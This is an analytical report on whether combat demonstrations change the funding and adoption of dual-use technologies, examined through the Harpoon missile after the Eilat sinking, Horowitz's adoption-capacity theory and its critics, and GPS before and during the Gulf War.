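# Wartime demonstrations and the funding and adoption of dual-use technologies

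## What is a wartime demonstration, and what can it change?

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. Radar directs air defences and airliners, jet engines power fighters and holiday flights, and GPS guides bombs and delivery vans. Armed forces paid for much of the early work on all three, and popular histories often credit a war with what happened next. In the usual account, officials neglect an invention until its use in battle shows what it can do, and then money and customers arrive. If that account is right, a technology's success depends partly on whether a war happens at the right time, and anyone trying to predict the next surge of spending should follow wars as closely as research. If it is wrong, people had already made the decisions that are credited to the battle.

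A wartime demonstration is the use of a technology in combat that outsiders see and take as evidence of its worth. Outsiders are people beyond the force that used it, such as legislators, foreign governments and manufacturers, and they may see the technology used without being convinced. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), the American strategist Bernard Brodie gives the example of the Prussian army's needle-gun, a rifle that a soldier could load at the breech while lying down. The gun did well against Denmark in 1864, which impressed the Prussian king so much that he ennobled its inventor. Austria fought that war as Prussia's ally, and its officers had every chance to study the gun, but the war did not persuade them to adopt it. Two years later the Prussians beat them with it at Sadowa.

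A turning point is a lasting change in a technology's funding or adoption that would not have happened when it did without a particular event. Timing matters because most useful technologies would eventually have been funded or adopted anyway. A battle can be a turning point if it brings a purchase forward by ten years, but not if it produces a year of enthusiasm before the budget returns to its old level.

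Adoption means an organisation's actual use of a technology, with the training, doctrine (the agreed way of fighting with it) and supply it needs. Buying the technology, even in large numbers, is only part of this. *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (Hayes and Smith, 1994), a US Naval War College study, reproduces the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman's list of what a new technology needs before it has military value: a workable concept of operations, training, enough munitions to keep fighting, repair facilities, skilled people from the operator up to the high command, and some immunity to cheap countermeasures.

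Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other services, countries or civilian markets. It can happen without a war. Brodie notes that the German firm Krupp brought out a much stronger armour plate in 1895, and that within three years every navy in the world was fitting it to new ships.

### How a programme lives or dies in a budget

Most of the best-known cases passed through the American defence budget, which funds a programme in stages. A programme begins as research, when a laboratory or company receives a modest sum to find out whether the technology can work, with no promise that anyone will buy it. If the results look good, senior Pentagon officials decide whether to begin full development and later, after testing, whether to begin production. Production is usually the most expensive stage because it commits a military service to years of purchases and to the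 crews, spare parts and bases they require.

Neither decision supplies any money. Each year the services propose their budgets, the Secretary of Defense's staff cut and rearrange them, and the president sends Congress a budget request. The appropriation is what Congress grants, and it may be more than the request, less, or nothing. For example, according to Engel in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense started an American strategic cruise missile programme in January 1972 on supplemental funds that Congress never appropriated.

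A programme can fail at any of these points. Officials may zero it out, meaning they give it no money in a budget plan, which ends it unless someone restores the funds. It may also run late. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, reported that technical problems had delayed a Navy helicopter avionics system by three years. By then, GAO found, the helicopters had too little service life left to justify the cost of fitting the whole system, and the Navy cancelled two of its three main components.

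A service chief, a secretary or a congressional committee can restore a programme, often without any battle. In June 1972 a staff captain telephoned Walter Locke, the naval officer who ran the cruise missile project, and told him to spend his new funds on work the Navy could use afterwards. Engel writes that this implied the Pentagon expected the project to last a year. It survived because civilians at the top of the department, above all Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements, wanted it. Television audiences learned of the resulting missile, the Tomahawk, in the 1991 Gulf War, long after the fights over whether to build it. War does add one funding route that peacetime lacks, or at least uses less, the supplemental appropriation, which is passed outside the annual cycle and can reach a programme in months.

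### Four effects, and the evidence for each

A success in combat could act at several places along this path. The most dramatic effect would be to rescue a programme from cancellation, as people often claim the Gulf War did for GPS. To show this, a historian needs a document from before the battle that leaves the programme unfunded or sets a date for its end, and a later one that restores the funds for reasons connected with the battle. The historian also needs evidence that nobody was already restoring them.

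The claim that a demonstration brought a programme more money is weaker and harder to test. It is better to compare the programme's budget after the war with the department's pre-war forecast than with its pre-war budget, because the programme may already have been due to grow. Most military budgets also rise in wartime, so the programme's share of the total is a better measure than the amount it receives.

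When armed forces make wider use of a technology they already own, the evidence is mostly outside the budget, in trained crews, revised manuals, ammunition stocks and regular exercises. Orders alone do not prove wider use, a problem that also applies to the drones that armed forces have bought since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Spread to other countries or to civilians shows up in export contracts, licences, foreign copies and commercial sales. Judging whether the battle influenced these buyers requires knowing whether they gave it as a reason and whether they had begun negotiating before it.

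With all four effects, it is easy to assume that a battle caused a change because the change came after it. A rising threat may lead to the battle and, separately, to the spending. Advocates will cite any convenient victory in support of a programme they already wanted, and other people may have been pushing for the change for years. Among the scholars whose theories Hayes and Smith compare, Barry Posen attributes such changes mainly to civilian leaders, Stephen Rosen to senior officers, and Vincent Davis to persistent officers in the middle ranks. Any of these groups could produce a new weapon soon after a battle that had little to do with it. But a programme that existed before a battle may still have changed its purpose or pace because of it.

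### Combat and staged shows

Governments also display weapons on purpose. Brodie divided military demonstrations into those that convey an intention and those that convey a capability, and he was willing to include the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because its purpose was to make an impression on Japan. But Egypt's missile crews in 1967 meant to sink a ship, and the impression they made abroad was incidental. In this report, a wartime demonstration requires only that an audience draw a conclusion from it, whether or not anyone meant to make an impression.

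*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) lists the usual peacetime methods of revealing military capabilities: speeches, parades, flyovers, arms shows, displays for foreign satellites and leaks to the press. It adds that a state may show off a technology it will never deploy, hoping a rival will waste money on countering it. Outsiders have good reason to discount staged shows, both because of this possible deception and because the owner picks the day and the conditions, with no enemy trying to make the technology fail. After China paraded a large number of new weapons in September 2025, Exner, in *Parsing China's Military Parade*, judged their performance in war unpredictable because the country had not fought a major conflict in decades. The Singapore-based scholar Drew Thompson, in *China Shows Off Hi-Tech Devices for Deterring Aggression*, called the event "performative" and doubted that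 it revealed how well China could make the systems work together.

A demonstration can have large effects even when it takes place outside combat and provides weak evidence. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was primarily a technology demonstration, and Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, credits it with setting off an enormous contest in national-security technology. Combat tests a weapon under conditions its owner does not fully control, but it also sacrifices secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal *International Security*, treats this as a trade-off in which a state gains political advantage by showing a hidden capability but loses some of its value in war. Brodie thought the most important secret about many weapons was that they existed. Using a weapon in battle reveals its existence to everyone, including allies.

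### The *Eilat* and the Harpoon

On 21 October 1967 two Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* about thirteen miles off Port Said with four Soviet-made Styx missiles. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, calls the sinking a global turning point for naval warfare, and Isegoria's *To this day, most warships have little staying power* (2026), which reproduces part of a book on naval combat, counts it as the first cruise-missile attack on a ship. The attackers were tiny Komar-class boats, which Steeljaw Scribe's *The Sinking of the INS Eilat* describes as developed from a motor torpedo boat, capable of 38 knots and armed with missiles with a range of 21 nautical miles. The Soviet Union had built and exported these boats before anyone had seen one sink a warship, so the demonstration cannot explain why the Styx existed, but it is of interest for how other navies responded.

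The US Navy began studying a sea-skimming, radar-guided missile in 1965, before the *Eilat* was sunk, according to the reference entry *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*. The missile was intended for use against surfaced submarines, which sailors called "whales", and so it was named the Harpoon. Soviet submarines then had to surface to fire their missiles, and one common type of missile needed guidance from the submarine after launch, which kept the submarine exposed for longer, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) explains. Housman (1985) writes that the Navy also knew about Soviet anti-ship missiles before the sinking. The Navy had not yet placed a contract for the Harpoon when the *Eilat* went down. The National Interest's *Warships Destroyed* gives the popular account, that McDonnell Douglas developed the missile in response to the sinking, but this does not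 fit the dates well.

In Engel's account, by contrast, the Harpoon grew out of a study that Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, ordered after the sinking from Elmo Zumwalt, then a rear admiral in charge of systems analysis. But Nitze had left that post to become Deputy Secretary of Defense in the summer of 1967, before the sinking, so he ordered the study either from his new office or before the *Eilat* was lost. The most likely way to reconcile the accounts is that a small anti-submarine project already existed and the sinking helped turn it into an anti-ship weapon.

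So the sinking of the *Eilat* probably did not save the Harpoon from cancellation. In October 1967 the Harpoon was a study without a contract, and no attempt to cancel it appears in these accounts. The Navy had cancelled an earlier cruise missile, the Regulus, during the 1960s, and did not revive it after the sinking.

The evidence that the sinking increased funding is stronger. After more than two years of study and tests, a Pentagon review council approved development in November 1970. But the fast-growing Soviet fleet, which worried Zumwalt regardless of the sinking, and his promotion to head of the Navy four months before the approval also contributed. Aircraft carrier officers saw the missile as a rival to their aircraft and dropped their opposition only after the Navy limited its range. The need for this compromise shows that the sinking had not settled the argument. Estimating the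 size of its effect on funding would require the Navy's spending plans from mid-1967, which the published accounts do not include.

Wider use inside the Navy came slowly. The Harpoon entered service in 1977, ten years after the sinking. In February 1981 GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* reported that it was aboard surface ships and submarines and ready for launch from aircraft, with a range of about 60 nautical miles and a cost of about $886,000 each. The submarine version owed more to internal Navy politics than to the Egyptian attack. Two officers got permission from Zumwalt's deputy to test it quietly, and Zumwalt, who suspected the submariners of seeking a larger submarine, found out afterwards.

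The Harpoon has no civilian market, so it can only spread to other countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists 31 foreign operators, including Israel and Egypt. Antiship missiles in general had spread to more than 70 nations by 2001, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Antiship Missiles Create New Challenges*. But other missile attacks soon followed the sinking of the *Eilat*. Egypt sank an Israeli fishing boat with a Styx in 1970, India fired nine Styx missiles at Pakistani warships and merchant vessels in 1971, and fleets fought missile battles in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A government ordering Harpoons in 1980 could consider all of these events, and the United States was by then willing to sell it the missile, so nobody can tell from a list of operators how much the first sinking mattered.

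## Why would success in battle change decisions that tests and studies did not?

The US Navy knew about Soviet anti-ship missiles before two Egyptian boats used them to sink the *Eilat*, yet the sinking seems to have helped turn the Harpoon into an anti-ship weapon. In principle, an official who has read a weapon's test reports should learn little from its first battle, because engineers have already measured its range, accuracy and failure rate, and the battle adds only a few uncontrolled firings. Scholars of military innovation, public policy and psychology have suggested several reasons why a battle might persuade people when reports had not. More than one can apply to the same battle, but they differ in whose mind changes and how long the change lasts.

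### What a battle adds to the evidence

The simplest reason is that combat, unlike tests, shows how a weapon performs when ordinary, tired crews use it against a real enemy. A legislator who distrusts the manufacturer's figures therefore has some reason to trust a success in battle.

How far it should move the legislator depends on how easily a useless weapon could have produced the same report. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A legislator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new system works. If it works, the probability that its first battle yields a reported success is 0.9. If it is useless, officials may still report a success, perhaps because the enemy blundered or another weapon did the damage, and the probability of that is 0.2. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of a success report from a working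 system by the chance of a success report from any system:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The legislator began by thinking the system probably useless and now thinks it probably works. Suppose instead that officials are eager for good news and nobody independent is counting the hits, so that publicity raises the probability of a reported success from a useless system to 0.7:

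(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

The legislator's belief now hardly changes. It would take six independent reports of this publicised kind to change it as much as one report did in the first calculation, and six briefings from the same press office are not independent. The American Patriot missile may be a real example of this problem, since analysts later disputed many of the interceptions that officials had reported in the 1991 Gulf War.

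A report of success in battle also changes people's minds less when they are already confident. An engineer who has seen the test data and puts the probability that the system works at 0.9 moves only to about 0.98, even on the more trustworthy report. So if battles change decisions by informing people, the largest changes of mind should come among those who never had the test data, and the programme's own staff should barely react. Even a legislator who is convinced that the system works may still think it costs too much.

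People do not revise their beliefs by formula. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers learn too much from a few striking events, especially events that they lived through or that had large consequences for their country. They notice what happened more than why it happened, so they repeat a successful policy in circumstances that no longer suit it. On this view, a filmed hit can influence them more than a hundred recorded test firings, and an audience may treat the publicised success in the second calculation as if it were the more trustworthy one in the first.

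But Jervis also stressed that people fit new information to what they already believe, which limits the influence of a vivid event. Austrian officers watched the Prussian needle-gun at close range in 1864 and were not persuaded. Because the theory can account for both the king of Prussia's enthusiasm and the Austrians' indifference, it predicts little about how people will respond to the next battle unless someone has first recorded what each audience believed.

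Sellers use both the information and its vividness when they advertise equipment as "combat-proven". A small state may have no test range and no way to check a brochure, so another army's war is the closest it has to an independent trial. But the label is weak evidence for that buyer, because the weapon worked against a particular enemy when used by particular crews, and the seller chooses which battles to mention. Sales that follow a war may also have other causes, since the war can frighten the buyer, or the price can fall once factories have expanded.

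### Who turns a success into a decision

Soldiers who have used equipment know how it behaved, and they often come home wanting more of it. Some later rise to posts where they can order it. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, reviewed a decade of research on such change from below, much of it about Iraq and Afghanistan, and the findings are mixed. Nina Kollars's study of gun trucks, which American soldiers armed and armoured themselves to protect convoys, found that informal networks of soldiers could solve the immediate problem without producing permanent change. Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan suggests that improvisation by units can even reduce the pressure on the army as a whole to learn. Demand from soldiers is therefore a good explanation for urgent wartime purchases, but a much weaker one for which changes last into peacetime, when the units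 that improvised have dispersed.

Armed forces resist change partly by design. The political scientist Stephen Rosen, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*, wrote that such organisations "are designed not to change", since a bureaucracy exists to perform set tasks in a uniform way. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that civilian leaders have to intervene. As Small Wars Journal explains his argument, civilians lack the knowledge to write new doctrine themselves, so they rely on "mavericks", officers who already think that change is necessary. A battle could help this alliance by giving civilians evidence that has not passed through the reluctant service's own reports, and by giving mavericks an example that a minister can understand.

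Posen drew his theory from Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. All three governments had reason to fear a major war by the late 1930s, so it is hard to tell how much the civilians contributed and how much the danger did.

Rosen, by contrast, put the struggle inside the service. As Griffin describes his account, change comes when one group of officers wins support for "a new theory of victory", an idea of how to win the next war. Rosen also found that the service has to alter its promotions so that officers with the new expertise can rise. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, a RAND study for the US Army, quote his demanding definition of a major innovation as one that forces one of a service's main combat arms to change how it operates and to drop or downgrade traditional missions. By that standard, a battle might lead to a purchase within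 months, but the innovation would come only once there were officers whose careers depended on it. Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, thought armed forces could respond to changes in the strategic situation and were not doomed to prepare for the last war.

The Harpoon fits both theories because it needed support from a civilian, Nitze, and an admiral, Zumwalt. The Tomahawk depended more on civilians. Two missiles from one navy in one decade cannot settle the argument, but they do show that a battle changes decisions only when someone in office, military or civilian, supports the change.

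John Kingdon interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a government acts when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood come together. He called the short period in which this happens a policy window, and noted that people with a favourite proposal often wait years for one. A focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that moves a neglected matter to the top of the political agenda, can open a window. If Kingdon is right, a battle mostly helps programmes that already have a design, an office and an advocate.

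Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Attention often rose after such events, but what followed depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. His findings apply imperfectly to war because the events he studied did harm, whereas a successful weapon is good news for its owner, who is at least as likely to become complacent as to reform. For navies that relied on large ships, however, the loss of the *Eilat* was a disaster of the sort he studied, even though the ship belonged to another country. Agenda theories also explain attention better than they explain funding.

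### Rivals and imitators

A foreign government may respond to a battle out of fear, whatever its own soldiers or legislators think. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition pushes states to copy their rivals' most successful military practices, because those that do not will suffer. Isaacson and colleagues agree that threats create this incentive. They add that states also have strong reasons to innovate if they want to overturn the existing order or have fewer resources than their rivals, and that states adapt what they copy to their own circumstances. When two rivals each react to the other's purchases, imitation becomes the feedback loop that arms race models describe.

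The evidence for quick copying is poor. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* concludes from the scholarly literature that only a handful of military innovations have spread quickly and widely, and that weapons spread more easily than the doctrine and organisation needed to use them. Isaacson and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 1990, which had a formidable stock of tanks, helicopters and missiles but serious weaknesses in doctrine, night training and maintenance. Their framework for predicting who will innovate rests on three case studies, of the Israeli army, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War of the 1930s. All three were successes, so they cannot show how often the same conditions failed to produce innovation.

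A government that sees a breakthrough demonstrated in battle can adopt it, develop a countermeasure, ally itself with a state that has it, or stay neutral. Counting only adopters would therefore understate how many governments the battle impressed.

### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain which of these responses a state chooses and how quickly an innovation spreads. He argues that every major military innovation has a "demonstration point". According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, he defines this as the first time a leading user's action makes the innovation's full potential reasonably well known internationally. A wartime demonstration can serve as this point, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. He assumes that ignorance is no longer the main obstacle after that, and that two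 requirements determine what happens.

One requirement is financial intensity, the resources a state must mobilise to adopt the innovation. It depends mostly on unit cost, but also on whether the technology has civilian uses, because commercial buyers then share the cost and spread the knowledge. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, contrasts railways, which merchants built across much of the world for their own reasons, with stealth aircraft, which have no civilian market and which few states can imitate.

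The other is organisational capital, the flexibility that lets a force change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz uses three indicators to assess it. He expects change to be easier for a force that defines its task broadly than for one that identifies itself with a single way of fighting, and he judges this from internal documents. He also expects a force that spends more on experiments to do better, which he measures from budgets. He expects older forces to find change harder, and he counts a military's age from the last change of regime or the last major war that the state lost. He estimates how much organisational capital an innovation demands from how much the first user had.

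These two requirements yield fairly definite predictions. As either rises, the innovation should spread more slowly and fewer states should try to adopt it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that demand upheaval in doctrine and organisation can favour smaller and more nimble ones. A first user should keep its lead longest when the organisational demands are high. An innovation that is both cheap and easy to absorb should spread quickly and give its inventor only a brief advantage. His four main cases differ on both requirements:

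| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organisational capital needed | How others responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies turned to submarines, anti-ship missiles or alliances |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Many capable states relied on American protection; new adopters appeared as costs fell |
| Battleships, around 1900 | Medium | Medium | The new dreadnought type made older fleets obsolete and helped Germany gain on Britain |
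| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Young groups took it up; many established ones did not |

The aircraft carrier shows why Horowitz gives organisation so much weight. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its leaders had built their careers on battleships and valued carriers mainly for aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, treated the carrier as a moving airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, even though the Pacific battles of the Second World War had already shown what carriers could do. Organisation also mattered on land. Horowitz notes that by the middle of the nineteenth century all the European powers had access to rifles, railways and the telegraph, but the Prussians, who had the needle-gun, were the first to work out how to combine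 them.

Patent evidence challenges his assumption about civilian uses. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, examined patents held by organisations that serve the defence sector and found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. However, patent citations record inventors building on earlier inventions. An invention can be widely cited even if no foreign army adopts the weapon it came from. The data would also omit inventions that governments keep secret.

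The YRIS reviewer raises a more basic objection, that the theory describes what states can do and neglects what they want. North Korea is poor and has nuclear weapons. The reviewer argues that a modern submarine and a fighter aircraft have similar unit costs and make roughly similar demands on organisation, yet far more states operate fighters. The reasoning can also become circular if analysts infer that a state had enough organisational capital from the fact that it succeeded. Horowitz recognised this and called for measuring organisational capital just before an innovation appears. That is possible for a navy with published budgets but much harder for other organisations, where his only large statistical test ran into trouble.

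### The dispute over 233 terrorist groups

Suicide bombing gave Horowitz many more possible adopters to study than carriers or nuclear weapons did. Its materials cost little, so money should not decide who uses it, but an organisation must change how it recruits and trains, and accept the deliberate loss of members. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz narrowed a database of 823 terrorist groups to the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He asked whether younger groups, with fewer fixed habits and fewer people able to block a change, were more likely to have used them.

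Younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, though the effect was clear only among groups with religious motives. Their estimated probability of adoption was between 50 and 60 per cent in their first five years, 27 per cent by year fifteen and below 1 per cent by year fifty-one. For other groups it never rose above 7.5 per cent, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. Links between groups also mattered, because the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut had demonstrated that the method could work, but learning how to organise it took personal contact. Al-Qaeda's leaders sent operatives to the Lebanese group Hezbollah to learn from the attack more than a decade after television had shown the results. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) similarly distinguishes, for states, between the demonstration effects of an innovator and the networks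 through which people pass on new practices.

In 2014, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli re-examined the data in *The spread of military innovations*. They concluded that the case no longer supported the theory once they had corrected problems in the research design. After Michael C. Horowitz replied, they restated their objections in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

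Gilli and Gilli's most damaging point concerns how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed, so a group founded in 1983 that lasted a year counted as 23 years old. The measure therefore reflected how recently a group had begun, which is a poor guide to how bureaucratic it had become. And 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already famous, so their founders may have intended to use it from the start. Gilli and Gilli also argued that size was a better measure of rigidity than age, but when they tested it, larger groups were no less likely to adopt suicide bombing and sometimes more likely.

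Horowitz answered that what mattered was whether a group was founded before or after the innovation's debut, and that his theory predicted less adoption among groups founded before 1981. He added tests that accounted for when groups had stopped operating. He also thought size had no place in the theory, and that the Gillis' categories were too coarse, since one of them ran from a hundred members to a thousand. His defence of the age measure considerably weakens his argument, because the effect of founding date could reflect the examples that founders had seen, with no role for rigidity.

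The other disagreement was about motive. Horowitz had assumed that all terrorist groups, being under constant threat, had an interest in any promising tactic. Gilli and Gilli replied that this assumption treats every group that did not want to use suicide attacks as one that could not. They tried to measure the incentive by counting the armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced, reasoning that a better-protected enemy is harder to hit by ordinary means. With this measure included, Horowitz's age variable was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of their nine models. He objected that the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to how well a police station or a bus is protected, and that the data stopped in 2001, before the decade when the tactic was used most. They answered that about three-quarters of suicide attacks struck security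 or political targets, and that errors in their measure would weaken the correlation they found, though this second point holds only if the errors are random.

Gilli and Gilli's measure of incentive is rough, and their re-analysis does not establish that incentive explains adoption better than Horowitz's theory does. It does remove the strongest statistical support for the theory, which now rests mostly on his historical cases. The re-analysis also shows why any wartime demonstration is hard to judge. A government that sees a weapon succeed but does not buy it may lack the money or the flexibility to adopt it, or may face no enemy against whom it would help, and the lack of a purchase is consistent with any of these reasons. Gilli and Gilli do not dismiss organisation in general, and in a separate article that draws on Horowitz's work, they argue that organisational difficulties hold back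 the spread of drone warfare.

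## Did the Gulf War save GPS?

The known attempts to cancel the Global Positioning System (GPS) came before the Gulf War, mostly in the early 1980s, and the system's supporters in the Pentagon and Congress had already defeated them. People who say that a war can rescue a neglected technology still often give GPS as their example. In the popular account, the American armed forces saw no use for GPS and kept trying to cancel it until early 1991, when the United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Soldiers used GPS to cross a desert with few roads or landmarks, and this secured its future. The account is right that the armed forces tried to cancel GPS and that soldiers came to depend on it in the desert.

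GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, which gives its distance from each satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its own clock were perfect, but receivers have cheap clocks, so they need a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error. Much of the argument over money was about how many satellites the Pentagon had to buy to guarantee users four in view at all times.

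### Cancelled and restored before the war

By the late 1960s the Navy, the Army and the Air Force each had a satellite navigation project. In April 1973 William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the services to combine their ideas in one programme under the Air Force. According to *The Global Positioning System*, a 1995 RAND study, a Pentagon review council rejected the first proposal that August because it was the Air Force's own design repackaged. In December the council approved a compromise with 24 satellites.

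GAO's *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System*, published in January 1979, noted that the official cost estimate of $1.7 billion for GPS left out more than $2.5 billion in related costs. Later that year the Office of the Secretary of Defense approved full-scale development but cut the budgets for 1981 to 1986 by about $500 million, or about 30 per cent. To save money, the programme office reduced the constellation from 24 satellites to 18 plus three spares, simplified the design and dropped a plan to offer a limited service in 1981.

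GPS came closest to cancellation in 1980 through 1982. The RAND study reports that its funding was zeroed out in those years and that the Secretary's office reinstated it, which the study cites as an example of weak support from the services. The Secretary's office had therefore both cut the programme and rescued it, because its staff wanted a cheaper GPS, while the services would have been content with none.

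Participants differ on who saved GPS. *The Origins of GPS, Fighting to Survive* (Parkinson, Powers and colleagues, 2010) credits Steve Gilbert, an Air Force colonel who moved from the programme to the Secretary's office and fought off repeated attempts to cancel it in the early 1980s. Bradford Parkinson was the programme's first director, and Gilbert had been his deputy. A former Assistant Secretary of the Air Force, interviewed in GPS World's *From “We don’t need it” to “We can’t live without it”*, credits Congress. He was on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee when a colleague from the Armed Services Committee asked him for reasons to keep GPS. He answered that it let intelligence agencies locate intercepted signals much more accurately, and Congress kept the programme going over the Air Force's objections. Both accounts come from supporters of GPS recalling events decades later,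 but both place the attempts to cancel it before the Gulf War. The latest date either gives for an attempt is the late 1980s, and the former official is unsure of it.

By January 1983 the programme was entering production. GAO's *Issues Concerning The Department Of Defense's Global Positioning System* (1983) described a plan to buy about 20,350 receivers and 28 satellites, with the satellites bought under a single multiyear contract that the Air Force expected to cost about $1.4 billion. The system was to be fully operational in September 1988. GAO also found that the Air Force had arranged no alternative to the Space Shuttle for launching the satellites because it did not consider GPS critical enough to need one. When the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the launches slipped by two years.

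In March 1988 the Secretary of the Air Force announced a return to 24 satellites, including three spares, because 18 had proved inadequate. The first production satellite was launched in February 1989. That June the Pentagon ordered 20 replacement satellites, although it had barely begun launching the ones they would replace and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was still more than a year away, in August 1990.

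The record therefore does not show that the Gulf War saved GPS. The plans that left GPS without money date from around 1980, and the Secretary's office had restored the funds by the early 1980s. It is harder to rule out that GPS would have lost satellites or been delayed by years without its success in the war, because American defence budgets fell after the Cold War. But no 1990 plan to cut or delay GPS has come to light, and the Pentagon had just ordered more satellites.

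### Why no service wanted to pay

The resistance to GPS persisted despite strong evidence of its performance. GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) reported that GPS was already significantly more accurate than any existing navigation system. Parkinson and colleagues write that the Air Force generally opposed deploying it even after tests between 1978 and 1980 had shown it to be by far the best system yet devised for bombing a target the crew could not see. More test data on its accuracy would therefore probably have changed few minds.

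Part of the difficulty was that GPS supported every service's missions but was no service's central mission. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system costs $10 billion and is worth $4 billion to each of three services. The Pentagon gains $2 billion by buying it, but a service that paid the whole bill would lose $6 billion, so each does best if another pays. The Air Force had to provide most of the money for the satellites, and it weighed that cost against aircraft it wanted more. Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998) quotes Xavier Kane, who had managed an earlier Air Force satellite project, recalling that fighter pilots thought GPS too expensive and that the Navy was "violently opposed" to any navigation satellites except its own.

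Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, objected to GPS because it expected an enemy to shoot the satellites down, according to the former Assistant Secretary. He found this odd, since its crews flew a few thousand feet above the ground and the satellites were 11,000 miles up. Others saw no need for GPS. The standard response from soldiers and civilians alike, according to GPS World's *Lost in the desert, they demanded GPS*, was "I do not need a satellite system to tell me!" Army tank crews argued that the war would come to them. Even the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, turned down Parkinson's invitation to send a representative, and one of its senior officials declared that the agency would never use GPS.

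The programme's managers responded by finding customers. Parkinson hung a sign on the office wall that listed dropping five bombs in the same hole as the first task, because senior officers understood accurate bombing more easily than the other benefits. The managers persuaded the Pentagon to use GPS signals to track test launches of the Navy's Trident missile, which brought them $66 million from the Navy and two more satellites. The satellites also carried sensors to detect nuclear explosions, which gave the arms-control and nuclear-warning agencies a stake in them. To reassure Congress about the cost, the Pentagon promised to retire 11 older navigation systems and charge civilian users a fee, but GAO doubted both promises.

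### What changed in the desert

The war's clearest effect was on receivers. The Army's portable military receiver weighed 19 pounds, cost $55,000 and used a design about six years old by the time it reached limited production. The programme office had therefore looked at smaller civilian sets before the war. AFRC News' *Evolution of GPS*, which draws on the history office of the Air Force's space acquisition centre, dates the effort to 1987 and says that a contract for more than 1,000 sets followed in 1989. When Army crews in Saudi Arabia began to get lost, some by more than ten miles, the office obtained a waiver of the usual purchasing rules and ordered as many sets as manufacturers could make. Soldiers also wrote home asking their parents for receivers.

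According to the RAND study, the Pentagon bought about 10,000 sets from the Californian company Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from its competitor Magellan. Other accounts give somewhat lower totals. Close to 90 per cent of the receivers used in the war were commercial models. Officials had already bought some civilian receivers on trial, and within months of the crisis they were issuing them widely to troops. This fits Kingdon's view that a crisis favours proposals that are already prepared.

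Receivers were still scarce. The 1st Infantry Division had about 600 for about 17,000 soldiers, and a company of 14 tanks had one or two. The division's commander, Thomas Rhame, told Nextgov that tanks without a receiver followed those that had one, and that he doubted the ground war could have ended in four days without GPS. Moving an armoured division at night through rain and sandstorms, in country without landmarks, was a nearly ideal demonstration of satellite navigation, which would have been less useful to soldiers in a European town.

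GPS was incomplete during the war. The RAND study reports 16 active satellites, AFRC News reports 19 in orbit, and GPS World's article on the Army reports only 12 in operation. Some of the difference may come from counting all satellites in orbit rather than only those in full working order. Operators moved satellites to improve coverage over the Gulf, but there were still gaps on most days.

The military's reliance on civilian receivers created a problem. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else. To keep enemies from aiming weapons with the open signal, the Pentagon added an error to it, a practice called selective availability, which limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. The Pentagon first switched the error on in March 1990. It switched it off in August because it had too few military receivers, and the error would have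 misled troops using civilian ones. It restored the error on 1 July 1991, after the war had ended.

### Adoption by order of Congress

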